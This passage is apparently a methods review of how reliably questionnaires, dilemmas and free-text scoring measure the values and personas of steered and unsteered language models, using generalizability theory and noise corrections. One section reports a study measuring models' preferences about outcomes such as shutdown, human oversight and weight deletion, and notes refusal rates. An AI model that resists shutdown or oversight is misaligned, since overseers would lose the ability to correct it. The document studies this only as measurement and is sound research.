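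As in the study of life stories by Wigler and colleagues, echoing the statement counts as error only if the claim is about the real person. In that case, any mistake in the statement affects all three instruments and inflates their agreement.

Zhang and colleagues could look for such mistakes because visitors to a website had voted on the personality of each famous persona. When the models had only the quotations or the summary, the questionnaire scores correlated with the votes at about 0.30. For the quotations, the same questionnaire scores correlated with the scenario choices at 0.68 for fictional characters and 0.81 for real people. The votes are noisy and cover only the broad traits, so 0.30 is too low as an estimate of accuracy. Even so, the models seem to have played somewhat mistaken versions of these people consistently. (The correlation with the votes was 0.95 when the prompt stated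 the traits, but the statement was based on the same votes.)

The existing data could better separate the two explanations. Every persona took every instrument under all five descriptions, so the researchers could correlate questionnaire scores from one description with scenario choices from another. A phrase that appears in only one description could not then raise both scores. Comparing the standard deviations under each description would show how much the spread changed.

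### Personas built from one questionnaire and tested on another

*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reports reliability estimates for both of its instruments, so we can calculate a ceiling on their agreement. The study began with 826 sets of GPT-4o's answers to the EPQR-A, a questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no items that measures extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism (roughly, a tendency to be hostile and to ignore rules) and the habit of giving socially desirable answers. Five models turned each set of answers into a description of a person. The models then played that person while answering the EPQR-A, followed by the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI).

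The two extraversion scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.99, which is as high as the internal consistency of the questionnaires allows. The neuroticism results varied more. The table uses Cronbach's alpha as the measure of reliability.

| Model | Alpha, EPQR-A | Alpha, BFI | Ceiling | Observed correlation | Implied true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
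| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The observed correlations between the two questionnaires are lowest for Llama 3.2 3B. After correcting for inconsistent answers between items, the questionnaires agree better for that model than for GPT-3.5, so much of the difference in agreement between the small Llama and the large models is noise.

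Psychoticism gives the opposite result. Based on studies of people, Amidei and colleagues expected it to go with low agreeableness on the BFI, but for four of the models the correlation was between −0.05 and 0.06. They suggest that the psychoticism scale's known unreliability may be responsible. For GPT-4o, however, unreliability limits the size of the observed correlation to 0.62, so an observed correlation of −0.05 implies a true one of only −0.08. For Llama 3.2 3B the correlation was +0.44, and random noise can shrink a negative correlation but cannot make it strongly positive. The expected relation is therefore missing from these personas.

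The personas were extremely far apart, which makes the agreement on extraversion and neuroticism less impressive. The input extraversion scores had a mean of 2.26 and a standard deviation of 2.79 on a scale from 0 to 6. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is 2.91, so nearly every persona was at one end or the other. When Amidei and colleagues set every persona to maximum neuroticism, Llama 3.1 70B's alpha for that trait fell from 0.91 to 0.27. Claude gave every persona a 6, so alpha could not be calculated because the scores had no variance.

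The descriptions probably echo questionnaire items here too. One EPQR-A item is about whether the person tends to keep in the background on social occasions, and in one generated description Alex "rarely stays in the background during social occasions". The BFI is a fairer test than a second EPQR-A because its items are different, but the model answered both questionnaires from the same description. Alpha also doesn't measure noise from wording or context. If the ceilings accounted for that noise, the implied true correlations would be higher, unless shared error from the description had already inflated the observed ones.

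### Steering without naming the value in the prompt

A researcher can avoid echoes of the prompt by steering the model in some other way. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) added activation vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values to several open models. They made two vectors per value. They calculated the "intrinsic" vector from answers to ordinary user questions, comparing answers that happened to express the value with those that did not. They calculated the "prompted" vector the same way, but from answers written after an instruction to prioritise the value.

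Both kinds of vector increased the expression of the target values on the PVQ, a set of dilemmas, and Value Portrait. For the dilemmas, a judge model compared steered answers with unsteered ones. In Value Portrait, a model reads 284 responses to real user questions and rates how similar each is to its own thinking. Han and colleagues used PVQ scores to choose where in the model to add the vectors, so the effects on the other two instruments are more convincing than the effect on the PVQ.

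These are average effects, so we cannot derive a ceiling from them. But one comparison suggests a real difference between instruments. Han and colleagues removed from each vector the part it shared with the other kind of vector, then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the rest. They gave the model the PVQ both as a questionnaire with six answer options and as open questions, whose answers GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. The table shows the average rise in the target value's score across five languages.

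| Vector | Questionnaire | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the shared part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the shared part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the part found only in the prompted vectors had more than three times the effect of the part found only in the intrinsic vectors, but on open questions the two effects were nearly equal. The questionnaire gap appeared in all five languages, so it is unlikely to be chance, while which part had the larger effect on open questions varied by language. In other experiments, Han and colleagues found that the prompted part makes the model more compliant with many kinds of instructions, including some unrelated to values. A questionnaire score may therefore partly reflect how readily the model follows instructions. If so, some of the disagreement between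 questionnaires and free text would remain even with perfectly reliable instruments.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* compares several steering methods on a single instrument. Its steering targets are the PVQ profiles of 152 people, chosen for their variety from a representative sample of 959 Americans. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote advice for each person in scenarios where values conflict, and GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the advice expressed each value. The model never took the PVQ, so the study measures how well the model's advice matches the target profile, not how well two instruments agree.

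| What the model received | Profile correlation with the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| A description of all 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 |
| Activation vectors for two relevant values | 0.34 |
| The most relevant values in the prompt | 0.37 |
| Trained add-ons for two relevant values | 0.38 |
| The most relevant values in the prompt, plus the add-ons | 0.52 |

The vectors and the trained add-ons raised the correlation well above 0.13 although the prompt mentioned no values at all, so better agreement doesn't require an echo of the prompt. (The model reached 0.13 without knowing anything about these people because its usual profile resembles theirs a little.)

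Even the best result, 0.52, looks modest, but noise could be a large part of the reason. Each correlation uses a single response and only the values that the scenario raised. If the claim is that the model expresses the profile it was given, that profile is known exactly, so the highest observable correlation is the square root of the rater's reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, that maximum would be 0.71, and the observed 0.52 would imply a true correlation of 0.74. The study reports a correlation of 0.48 between the rater's scores and human ratings, but this isn't the rater's reliability because the human ratings are noisy too. Each method produced 132 responses per person, so averaging the ratings across responses before computing the correlation would remove much of the noise.

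### Ratings, choices and free answers from unsteered models

The largest comparison of instruments used unsteered models. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave 5,144 situations to 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. For every situation, the model rated ready-made responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own answer. It took the PVQ-40 separately. Fifteen configurations were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and many of these did not answer in a usable format.

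In one of the situations, which involves a divorce, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. When it had to choose between responses, it preferred a different one in all eight comparisons. In its own answer, it recommended seeing a divorce attorney and making a plan.

Chetvergov and colleagues calculated a profile over Schwartz's ten values for each instrument and correlated the profiles within each configuration.

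| Instruments | Configurations | Median profile correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Choices and free text | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Ratings and free text | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| PVQ-40 and free text | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

A correlation over ten values is imprecise. For a single configuration with a correlation of 0.50, the 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the medians are more informative than the ranges.

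Shared error probably inflates the 0.73. To turn ratings into a value profile, Chetvergov and colleagues had a scoring model called ValueLlama score each ready-made response on the ten values, then weighted those scores by the tested model's ratings. The profile based on choices uses the same scores, so if ValueLlama wrongly reads a response as expressing security, the mistake enters both profiles. They also measured how much more similar two profiles were when they came from the same situation than when they came from different ones. This difference was between 0.44 and 0.87 for ratings and choices, depending on the configuration, but between 0.03 and 0.13 for ratings and free text, which ValueLlama has to score afresh rather than reusing existing scores.

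A simpler test, which doesn't use the scorer, checks whether a model chooses the response it rated higher. Across the 17 configurations with enough data, models did so a median of 70% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Ten of the 17 met all of the study's criteria for a consistent relation. The ratings and choices therefore agree, but the 70% figure doesn't show how closely the underlying preferences match.

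Free answers and choices may also agree better than the value profiles suggest. When the researchers offered models their own earlier answers alongside the ready-made responses, the models usually chose their own. The median was 0.79 on a scale where 1 means always choosing one's own answer and −1 means never choosing it. If the free answers expressed very different values from those behind the choices, we might expect the models to reject them more often. But a model could also choose its own answer because it is more detailed or in a familiar style.

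The study reports no reliabilities for the profiles, since each model answered each prompt once at temperature zero. Chetvergov and colleagues could still estimate some from the data by calculating a separate choice profile for each order of the options, or by splitting the situations into random halves and correlating the two resulting profiles. The second method would also work for ratings and free text.

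### How the scorer limits agreement with free text

The same free text can produce different value profiles depending on the scorer. Chetvergov and colleagues scored the free-text answers in five ways. Their main method extracts the statements in an answer that concern values, then uses ValueLlama to decide whether each statement supports or opposes a value. Three others apply DeBERTa, a classifier that detects only whether a value is present, to the extracted statements, to separate sentences or to the whole answer. The fifth uses FULCRA, a model that gives every answer a signed score on each value.

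| Scorers | Correlation for single answers | Correlation for a model's average profile |
|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama and DeBERTa, both on extracted statements | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| DeBERTa on extracted statements and on sentences | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| DeBERTa on sentences and on whole answers | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Averaging over thousands of answers barely raised the correlation between ValueLlama's and DeBERTa's scores. If their errors had been independent from one answer to the next, averaging even a hundred answers would have raised a correlation of 0.29 to about 0.98. The scorers must therefore differ systematically, with each detecting some values more readily than others. Collecting more text can't remove this kind of error, so a researcher would have to average over several scorers.

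If we treat the scorers as interchangeable, the correlation between two of them estimates the reliability of a profile from one. ValueLlama's average profiles correlate at 0.39 with DeBERTa's and at 0.71 with FULCRA's. With these reliabilities, free-text profiles could correlate at most at 0.63 or 0.84 with even a perfectly reliable instrument. The observed correlation of 0.43 between ratings and free text would then imply a true correlation of 0.69 or 0.51. On either estimate, scorer noise explains only part of the disagreement.

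These estimates are rough for two reasons. First, DeBERTa counts a criticism of power as an expression of power, whereas ValueLlama counts it as opposition. Some of their disagreement comes from this difference rather than from error, so 0.39 is too low as a reliability. Second, ValueLlama also scored the ready-made responses, so its systematic biases affect both the rating profiles and the free-text profiles, which raises the observed correlation. Using different scorers for the ready-made responses and the free answers would avoid this second problem.

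The choice of scorers to compare can change the conclusion. DeBERTa on sentences and DeBERTa on whole answers agree at 0.97, but they are the same classifier and share its errors. Their agreement therefore shows only that dividing the text into sentences matters little, not that the ceiling is near 1.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Three annotators labelled the values in 200 of the free answers, and their agreement on whether a value was present had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If that is treated as the reliability of one annotator, the average of three would have a reliability of 0.68, and a flawless scorer would correlate with that average at about 0.82. The researchers then measured how well each scorer separated values that most annotators saw from those they did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FULCRA reached 0.89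 on the 91 answers for which it had scores, and DeBERTa, applied to extracted statements, reached 0.78 on all 200. ValueLlama, the scorer behind the published correlations, reached 0.59. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ValueLlama, which was not built to detect mere presence, but it also found no values in 47% of the free answers.

### The PVQ-40 and free text

In *STONIC*, the median correlation between the PVQ-40 and free text was 0.037, and the correlation was positive in only 8 of the 14 configurations. Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that researchers should not pool a questionnaire with free text by default. They expected a weak relation because the PVQ portraits don't correspond to any of the situations. This is also the only pair in the comparison in which ValueLlama scored just one of the two instruments, so its errors can't raise the correlation by affecting both sets of scores.

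Much of the disagreement concerns universalism, which ranks second of the ten values in the average PVQ profile but ninth in the average free-text profile. ValueLlama found it in only 4.5% of its judgments of free answers, but it was nearly always supported when it appeared, so the models may simply have had few occasions to mention it. A free-text score depends on which topics come up as well as on what the model favours. The leading values also changed with the source of the situations, from benevolence in one collection to conformity or security in others.

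The scorer matters just as much. When Chetvergov and colleagues scored the same extracted statements with DeBERTa, universalism moved from near the bottom of the average profile to the top. The average PVQ and free-text profiles have a rank correlation of 0.15. By a rough calculation, moving universalism from ninth place to first in the free-text profile, while keeping the other nine values in the same order, would raise the correlation to 0.48.

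We also don't know how reliable the PVQ scores were, because each model took the questionnaire only once, in a single wording with male portraits. The single SVS session on the Flowers Team's leaderboard has the same problem. The near-zero correlation shows that this PVQ profile doesn't predict this scorer's ratings of free text. Showing that the models report one set of values and express another in their writing would require several forms of the questionnaire, a second scorer and situations where universalism could reasonably appear.

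## Studies that split the variation among model, instrument and repetition

A questionnaire and a set of dilemmas may give conflicting results for a steered model because the model's answers vary from run to run, or because the two instruments consistently measure different things. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to repeat every instrument on every target. Zhang and colleagues repeated only their questionnaire, and Chetvergov and colleagues ran each prompt once. With those repetitions, generalizability theory can estimate how much each source contributes to the variation. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s for tests of people.

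### How generalizability theory divides the variance

In the invented example below, three steering targets each take a questionnaire twice and a set of dilemmas twice. Each cell lists the tradition scores from the two runs.

| Steering target | Questionnaire | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes tradition | 6, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Prizes benevolence | 4, 5 | 2, 1 |
| Prizes power | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

The two runs in every cell differ by one point, which gives the repeat noise a variance of 0.5.

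The next step is to average the two runs and compare the instruments. The questionnaire average is higher than the dilemma average by 1 point for the tradition target, 3 for the benevolence target and 2 for the power target. The average gap of 2 points is a shift common to all three targets, so it doesn't affect their order. The gaps have a variance of 1.0. Repeat noise accounts for 0.5 of this, and the interaction between target and instrument accounts for the other 0.5. Each gap contains two interaction effects, one per instrument, so the variance of the interaction is half of that, 0.25.

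Finally, the targets' averages over all four runs are 5, 3 and 2.5, and their variance is 1.75. This includes 0.25 / 2 from the interaction and 0.5 / 4 from repeat noise. Subtracting both leaves 1.5 for the stable differences between targets.

These three variance components are enough to predict the correlations. Two runs of the same instrument share the target differences and the interaction, so they should correlate at (1.5 + 0.25) / 2.25, or 0.78. A run of the questionnaire and a run of the dilemmas share only the target differences, so they should correlate at 1.5 / 2.25, or 0.67. Dividing 0.67 by 0.78, as in Spearman's correction, gives 0.86 as the correlation without repeat noise. (Estimates from only three targets would be far too uncertain to use in practice.)

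The same components also predict the reliability of a design that nobody has run yet:

reliability of the average = target / (target + interaction / instruments + repeat noise / (instruments × runs of each))

Averaging four runs of the questionnaire would give 0.80, while averaging two runs of the questionnaire and two of the dilemmas would give 0.86. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, explain the method for researchers who record brain and heart activity. They call estimating the components a generalizability study and making the prediction a decision study. Each condition the researcher varies, such as the instrument or the wording, is a facet.

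The formula gives the generalizability coefficient, which ignores common shifts. The dependability coefficient is stricter because it counts them as error, which makes sense when a fixed cut-off decides the result. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 open models rate 189 interviews for depression, crossing the models with five wordings and several answer formats. A rating from one model with one wording and format had a dependability of only 0.11, mostly because some raters scored everyone higher than others did. Stable differences between participants made up 10.5% of the variance, and all the components involving participants made up 31%, so the generalizability coefficient would be about 0.34. The generalizability coefficient is the relevant one for questions about the order of steering targets.

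### Five instruments for the preferences of unsteered models

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the method to eight unsteered models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study concerns what models prefer for themselves. It covers 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. Five instruments measured how willing each model was to accept each outcome:

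- a choice between two described outcomes
- a prediction of which outcome the model would choose
- a game in which the model collects points until the stated cost becomes too high, with the cost in numbered steps
- the same game with the cost described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another

Hung ran every instrument five times on every model at temperature 1. The instruments use different units, so Hung standardised the scores separately for each combination of model and instrument. Five models had complete data, and their scores gave these components:

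| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome: preferences that all models show on all instruments | 0.1883 |
| Instrument by outcome: preferences that all models show on one instrument | 0.3124 |
| Model by outcome: one model's own preferences on all instruments | 0.0279 |
| Model by instrument by outcome: one model's own preferences on one instrument | 0.1963 |
| Residual: differences between repeated runs | 0.3279 |

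The top two rows are the same for every model, so only the other three show how well instruments agree about the differences between models. Comparing models this way amounts to measuring profile agreement after subtracting the average profile.

Two runs of one instrument share both of the model's own components:

repeat reliability = (0.0279 + 0.1963) / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.41

Single runs of two different instruments share only the model-by-outcome component:

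expected correlation = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.05

Repeat noise is large, but it explains little of the disagreement between the two instruments. They would correlate at about 0.05, and removing all the repeat noise would raise this only to 0.05 / 0.41, or 0.12. If repeat noise were the only problem, they would correlate at their ceiling of 0.41.

Leaving the average profile in the comparison improves agreement surprisingly little. Two instruments would then correlate at about 0.21, or 0.30 without repeat noise, because they also give different results for which outcomes models generally prefer.

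Hung reports that 87.6% of the stable variance that distinguishes the models depends on the instrument. To check whether the method itself could produce such a figure, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which all five instruments measured identical preferences. The share should have been zero in these studies, but it averaged 27.8% and reached 44.2% in the most extreme one. This happens because the instruments differ in precision, and the calculation counts some of that difference as disagreement. Even instruments that agreed perfectly would therefore appear to have a corrected correlation of about 0.72. The bias is sizeable, but far too small to produce the measured 87.6%.

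Hung also analysed each outcome separately, which corresponds to rank-order agreement. For human oversight, a single run of one instrument had a repeat reliability of 0.47, and the corrected correlation between instruments was 0.77. For deletion of a model's weights (its learned parameters), the repeat reliability was higher, at 0.58, but the estimated correlation between instruments was zero, so higher repeatability did not mean closer agreement.

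These single-outcome estimates are rough because each compares only five models. For four of the 15 outcomes, including weight deletion, the estimated variance between models was negative, which a real variance cannot be, so Hung set it to zero. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, listed negative estimates among the method's known problems. Negative estimates here mean that the data could not separate the models, whose preferences may still differ.

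### Wording noise that looks like disagreement between instruments

Hung planned to vary the wording and the context but ran each instrument with only one wording and one context. Rocha and colleagues call a condition held fixed in this way a hidden facet, because it affects the scores but the data cannot separate its effects from the rest. If an odd phrase in the exchange-rate question makes GPT-5.6 Sol unusually averse to shutdown, the effect recurs in all five runs, and the calculation counts it as disagreement between instruments.

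The table shows how much this could matter, assuming that some part of the 0.1963 comes from wording. Both correlations exclude repeat noise.

| Part of the 0.1963 due to wording | Correlation between two wordings of one instrument | Correlation between instruments, each averaged over many wordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Half | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Nine tenths | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| All | 0.12 | 1.00 |

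Hung's data fit every row equally well, so the 0.12 applies only to these five instruments exactly as worded. The simulation can't settle this either, since it contained no wording effects.

Across the 15 outcomes, with scores averaged over all eight models and all runs, choosing an outcome correlated at 0.99 with predicting that choice, which is nearly the same question in different words. The two versions of the points game, with costs in numbers or in words, correlated at 0.86. But the choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical game and at −0.29 with the verbal one. If small changes of wording had strong effects, the near-identical pairs should have disagreed more. The bottom row of the table therefore looks unlikely, but it is still possible because averaging over models hides any wording effect that differs between them.

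The negative correlation may come from a wording mistake in the verbal game. The published version describes only unpleasant outcomes, so Hung had to write the wording for pleasant ones, and a mistake in its direction would reverse some of the scores. Both low correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 15 outcomes. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.01 runs from about −0.50 to 0.52.

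### Five models and missing answers

The method needs a score in every cell, and 158 of the 3,000 cells had none. All the gaps were in Claude, Hermes and Llama, so Hung had to leave those three models out. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions, and every usable exchange rate it gave was exactly zero. Hermes often ran out of space before finishing its answer. All eight models had passed a 50-question screen for refusals before the study began.

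These exclusions probably made the remaining models more alike. Their average profiles correlate with one another at 0.62 to 0.95, while Claude's correlates with the other models' at no more than 0.54. Reliability depends on how much the models differ, so the model-by-outcome component might have been larger if the analysis had included Claude. For the same reason, instruments might agree better on steered models, which researchers deliberately make different.

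Gemini stayed in the analysis even though 96% of its exchange rates were exactly zero. Standardising scales up such a flat profile until it varies as much as any other, so a few stray answers can look like strong preferences. Hung's checks limit how much this could have affected the result. The share of variation that depends on the instrument stayed between 0.777 and 0.934 when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that the verbal game could not grade properly. The corresponding corrected correlations are 0.07 to 0.22.

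Those checks reuse the same data, so they don't show how much the result would change with new models and outcomes. A rough 95% interval for the corrected correlation, calculated from the published components and degrees of freedom, runs from about 0.01 to 0.26. Agreement would be poor anywhere in that range, so the conclusion that agreement is low is much more secure than predictions based on the estimate of 0.12.

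### How many instruments and repeats a claim needs

One such prediction is that a model's preference profile would need about 38 instruments, with five runs of each, to reach a generalizability coefficient of 0.80. More repeats would hardly help. Starting from five instruments and five runs, doubling the runs would raise the coefficient from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. The same 25 runs per outcome give very different results depending on how a researcher divides them:

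| Instruments | Runs of each | Predicted coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.57 |

The figure of 38 is very uncertain, because the interval above corresponds to anything from about 15 instruments to several hundred. The estimate also depends on new instruments differing from the existing ones about as much as those differ from each other, so 38 variations on the forced choice would not be enough. If most of the apparent disagreement between instruments is wording noise, a researcher could reach the same reliability with several wordings of a few instruments.

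A claim about what a model prefers, whichever instrument is used, requires 38 instruments, but most comparisons of two instruments make a narrower claim. Brennan (1992) points out in *Generalizability Theory* that the investigator decides which conditions a claim should cover. Someone who asks only whether the PVQ agrees with one set of dilemmas has already chosen both instruments, and needs enough wordings, contexts and repeats to measure each one well. Five runs are enough to raise the repeat reliability of Hung's instruments from 0.41 to 0.77.

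The number of repeats needed also depends on what is being distinguished. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) counted the brands that models recommended and found a coefficient of 0.96 with five runs across 250 questions. Across five versions of a single question, five runs gave only 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. Żatuchin withdraws the study's earlier advice on fixed numbers of runs, partly because it came from synthetic data, and recommends a pilot instead.

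Two studies of steered models show a similar contrast in how much variance the persona explains. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that it accounted for 89.5% of the variance in observers' ratings, nearly as much as in the self-reports. *Measure what Matters* (2025) gave personas situational judgment tests and found that the persona accounted for only 3.75% of the variance in responses, while the scenario accounted for about 39%. The first study compared total scores for personas that were extremely far apart. The second analysed responses to single scenarios, where a small persona effect is less of a concern because responses can be averaged. If every persona answers the same scenarios, the 39% shifts all their scores equally and does not affect comparisons between them. Even if the remaining 57% is all noise, averaging about 61 scenarios would bring the reliability to 0.80, provided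 they all measure the same trait.

### Dividing a budget among items, wordings and repeats

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used the same kind of prediction to decide how to spend a fixed number of calls to unsteered models. The aim was to estimate a model's average score, and in simplified form the error in that average is:

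error variance = items / N + wordings / V + items by wordings / (N × V) + repeat noise / (N × V × R)

N, V and R are the numbers of items, wordings and repeats. Repeats reduce only the last term, and adding items or wordings reduces that term just as well. Asking a new item once therefore usually helps more than repeating an old one.

Messing tested this on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One plan was to ask each question three times in the same wording. A second plan, guided by the variance components, was to add new questions until all 200 were used and then add wordings. The first plan's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the second's. A third plan also added new questions first but kept to one wording, so it stopped improving when the questions ran out. With large budgets, the second plan had about half the error of the third.

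Where a language model judges the answers, the choice of judge can be the largest source of variation. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the estimated average, while wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many judgments as the original design. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only 5% more and required 120 times as many judgments as the original.

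Adding judges removes only the errors they don't share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons, and the models agreed with one another more than with expert human raters. Combining the models' ratings made them a worse guide to how much the pupils learned.

Messing's percentages don't carry over directly to steered models, because they include shared shifts, such as the effect of a hard item, which change an average score but not the order of steering targets. Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on computer tasks, does bear on order. The software through which a model worked changed the scores of different models by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking, but separated none when Messing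 included this interaction between model and software.

The wordings also have to be equivalent, as Nguyen and Ahmad found with their question about God. Messing requires them to share the task, the content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. One of the five MMLU prompts did not meet these requirements because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many of its answers ran on until they were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

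### A coefficient that could be almost anything

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, shows the risk of relying on a small sample of models. Gringras tested six unsteered models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a question among several copies. From the 60,112 scored responses, Gringras estimated how well a model's average safety score would generalise to other benchmarks and scaffolds. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

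The interval is so wide because the calculation could use only five models, and collecting more responses from the same five would not fix that. Small changes in the analysis also changed the estimate a lot. It rose to 0.58 without the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and was 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model. Gringras predicts a coefficient of 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, but this prediction is based on the 0.251 estimate and carries all of its uncertainty.

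The low estimate also means something different from Hung's. The four benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals, so a model may do well on one and badly on another without any of them being faulty. Hung's instruments all covered the same outcomes, so only Hung's low coefficient reflects disagreement between instruments that should agree.

Gringras's results show why interactions need their own estimate, because large effects on individual models can cancel out in the average. On the sycophancy benchmark, the scaffold that splits up questions changed the average share of safe answers by only 0.2 percentage points, but it lowered the share by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

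### The design that a study of steered models needs

To separate noise from real disagreement between two instruments, a researcher would have every steered model answer every wording of both instruments after every conversation. A questionnaire and a set of dilemmas can't share wordings, so each would need its own, but both could follow the same conversations.

Suppose such a study produced these components for tradition scores:

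| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Target | 1.0 |
| Target by instrument | 0.2 |
| Target by wording | 0.4 |
| Target by context, the same on both instruments | 0.3 |
| Repeat noise | 0.1 |

The true correlation between the instruments, averaged over all wordings and contexts, is 1.0 / 1.2, or 0.83. Single runs after different conversations would correlate at 1.0 / 2.0, or 0.50. A researcher who repeated one wording in one context could correct only for the noise between repeats, which would give 1.0 / 1.9, or 0.53. Most of the gap between 0.53 and 1 would then look like disagreement between the instruments, although most of it is noise from wording and context.

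With 16 runs per instrument, using four wordings in each of four contexts would raise the expected correlation between the two instruments to 0.72, compared with 0.52 for 16 repeats of one wording in one context. Both figures assume that the two instruments are given after different conversations. If they were given after the same conversation, shared error would raise the correlation between single runs from 0.50 to 0.65.

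The wording of the steering prompt can be another facet. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tests whether a persona's effects carry over when only the wording changes, when only the examples in the prompt change, and when both change. When a judge scores free text, its instructions also need several wordings. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored the same 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times. Its reliability was therefore 1.000, which is not evidence of the judge's quality. As a remedy, the study proposes scoring 210 responses with three paraphrases of the instructions, although three are too few for a precise estimate.

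Steering studies have a large advantage over those of Hung and Gringras because a researcher can write 50 or 100 steering targets in an afternoon, whereas the number of leading models to compare is limited. With 50 targets, two instruments, four wordings and four contexts, the design requires 1,600 administrations, or 64,000 calls if each instrument has 40 items and each item gets its own call. Hung's 11,528 calls took 102 minutes, so at the same pace the calls would take less than ten hours, plus the time to generate the conversations. Repeating a small part of the study would be enough to estimate the repeat noise.

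## Correcting for noise and testing whether disagreement remains

A researcher who knows the reliabilities of a questionnaire and a set of dilemmas can correct their correlation for noise with one division. But the reliabilities are only estimates, and a small error in a low estimate changes the corrected correlation a lot. If both instruments have a reliability of 0.20, an observed correlation of 0.10 implies a true correlation of 0.50. A researcher who estimated both reliabilities at 0.08 would get 1.25, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

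### Why dividing by an estimate is risky

In their work on image classifiers, Li and Ni corrected the correlation between two difficulty scores for noise, separately for each of 100 classes of about 500 images. They got impossible values for 70 of the classes. They estimated the reliabilities from two training runs. Some of the estimates were near zero, and others were negative, as some of Hung's variance estimates were, with the lowest at −0.06.

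Li and Ni proved that taking the correlation from one set of runs and the reliabilities from another doesn't solve the problem, although it prevents a fluke in one from affecting the other. The mean squared error of the corrected correlation is infinite, even if we count only the studies in which both estimated reliabilities are positive.

The squared result is proportional to one divided by the estimated reliability. An estimate is about a tenth as likely to fall between 0.0001 and 0.001 as between 0.001 and 0.01, but the squared result there is about ten times as large. Each tenfold step toward zero therefore adds about the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many steps, so the average is infinite. Using separate runs doesn't stop an estimated reliability from landing near zero.

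The proof requires that, once the true values are fixed, the correlation is independent of the reliability estimates. It also requires that the probability of an estimate falling in any small interval just above zero is at least proportional to the interval's width. The noise doesn't have to be normally distributed. With many targets or high reliability, estimates that close to zero become extremely rare, so the problem matters most in small studies with noisy instruments, including many steering studies.

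Cutting impossible corrected correlations back to 1 or −1 keeps the error finite, but it can still be large. One of Li and Ni's simulations used 50 units, a true correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.2 for both measures. The mean squared error was 0.12 without any correction and 0.52 with the correction and the cut-off. Correcting therefore roughly doubled the typical error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error.

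### A correction that sometimes declines

Li and Ni's own method corrects a correlation only when the data clearly support it. Suppose 50 steering targets each answer three forms of both instruments. The method then has four steps:

1. For each instrument, divide the variation between targets by the variation between forms of the same target (in statistical terms, the mean square between units by the mean square within them). If the instrument measured nothing stable, this ratio would be about 1.
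2. Check that the ratio is above 1.36 for both instruments. An instrument with zero reliability would pass this test one time in ten.
3. If either instrument fails, report the uncorrected correlation and say that the correction was declined.
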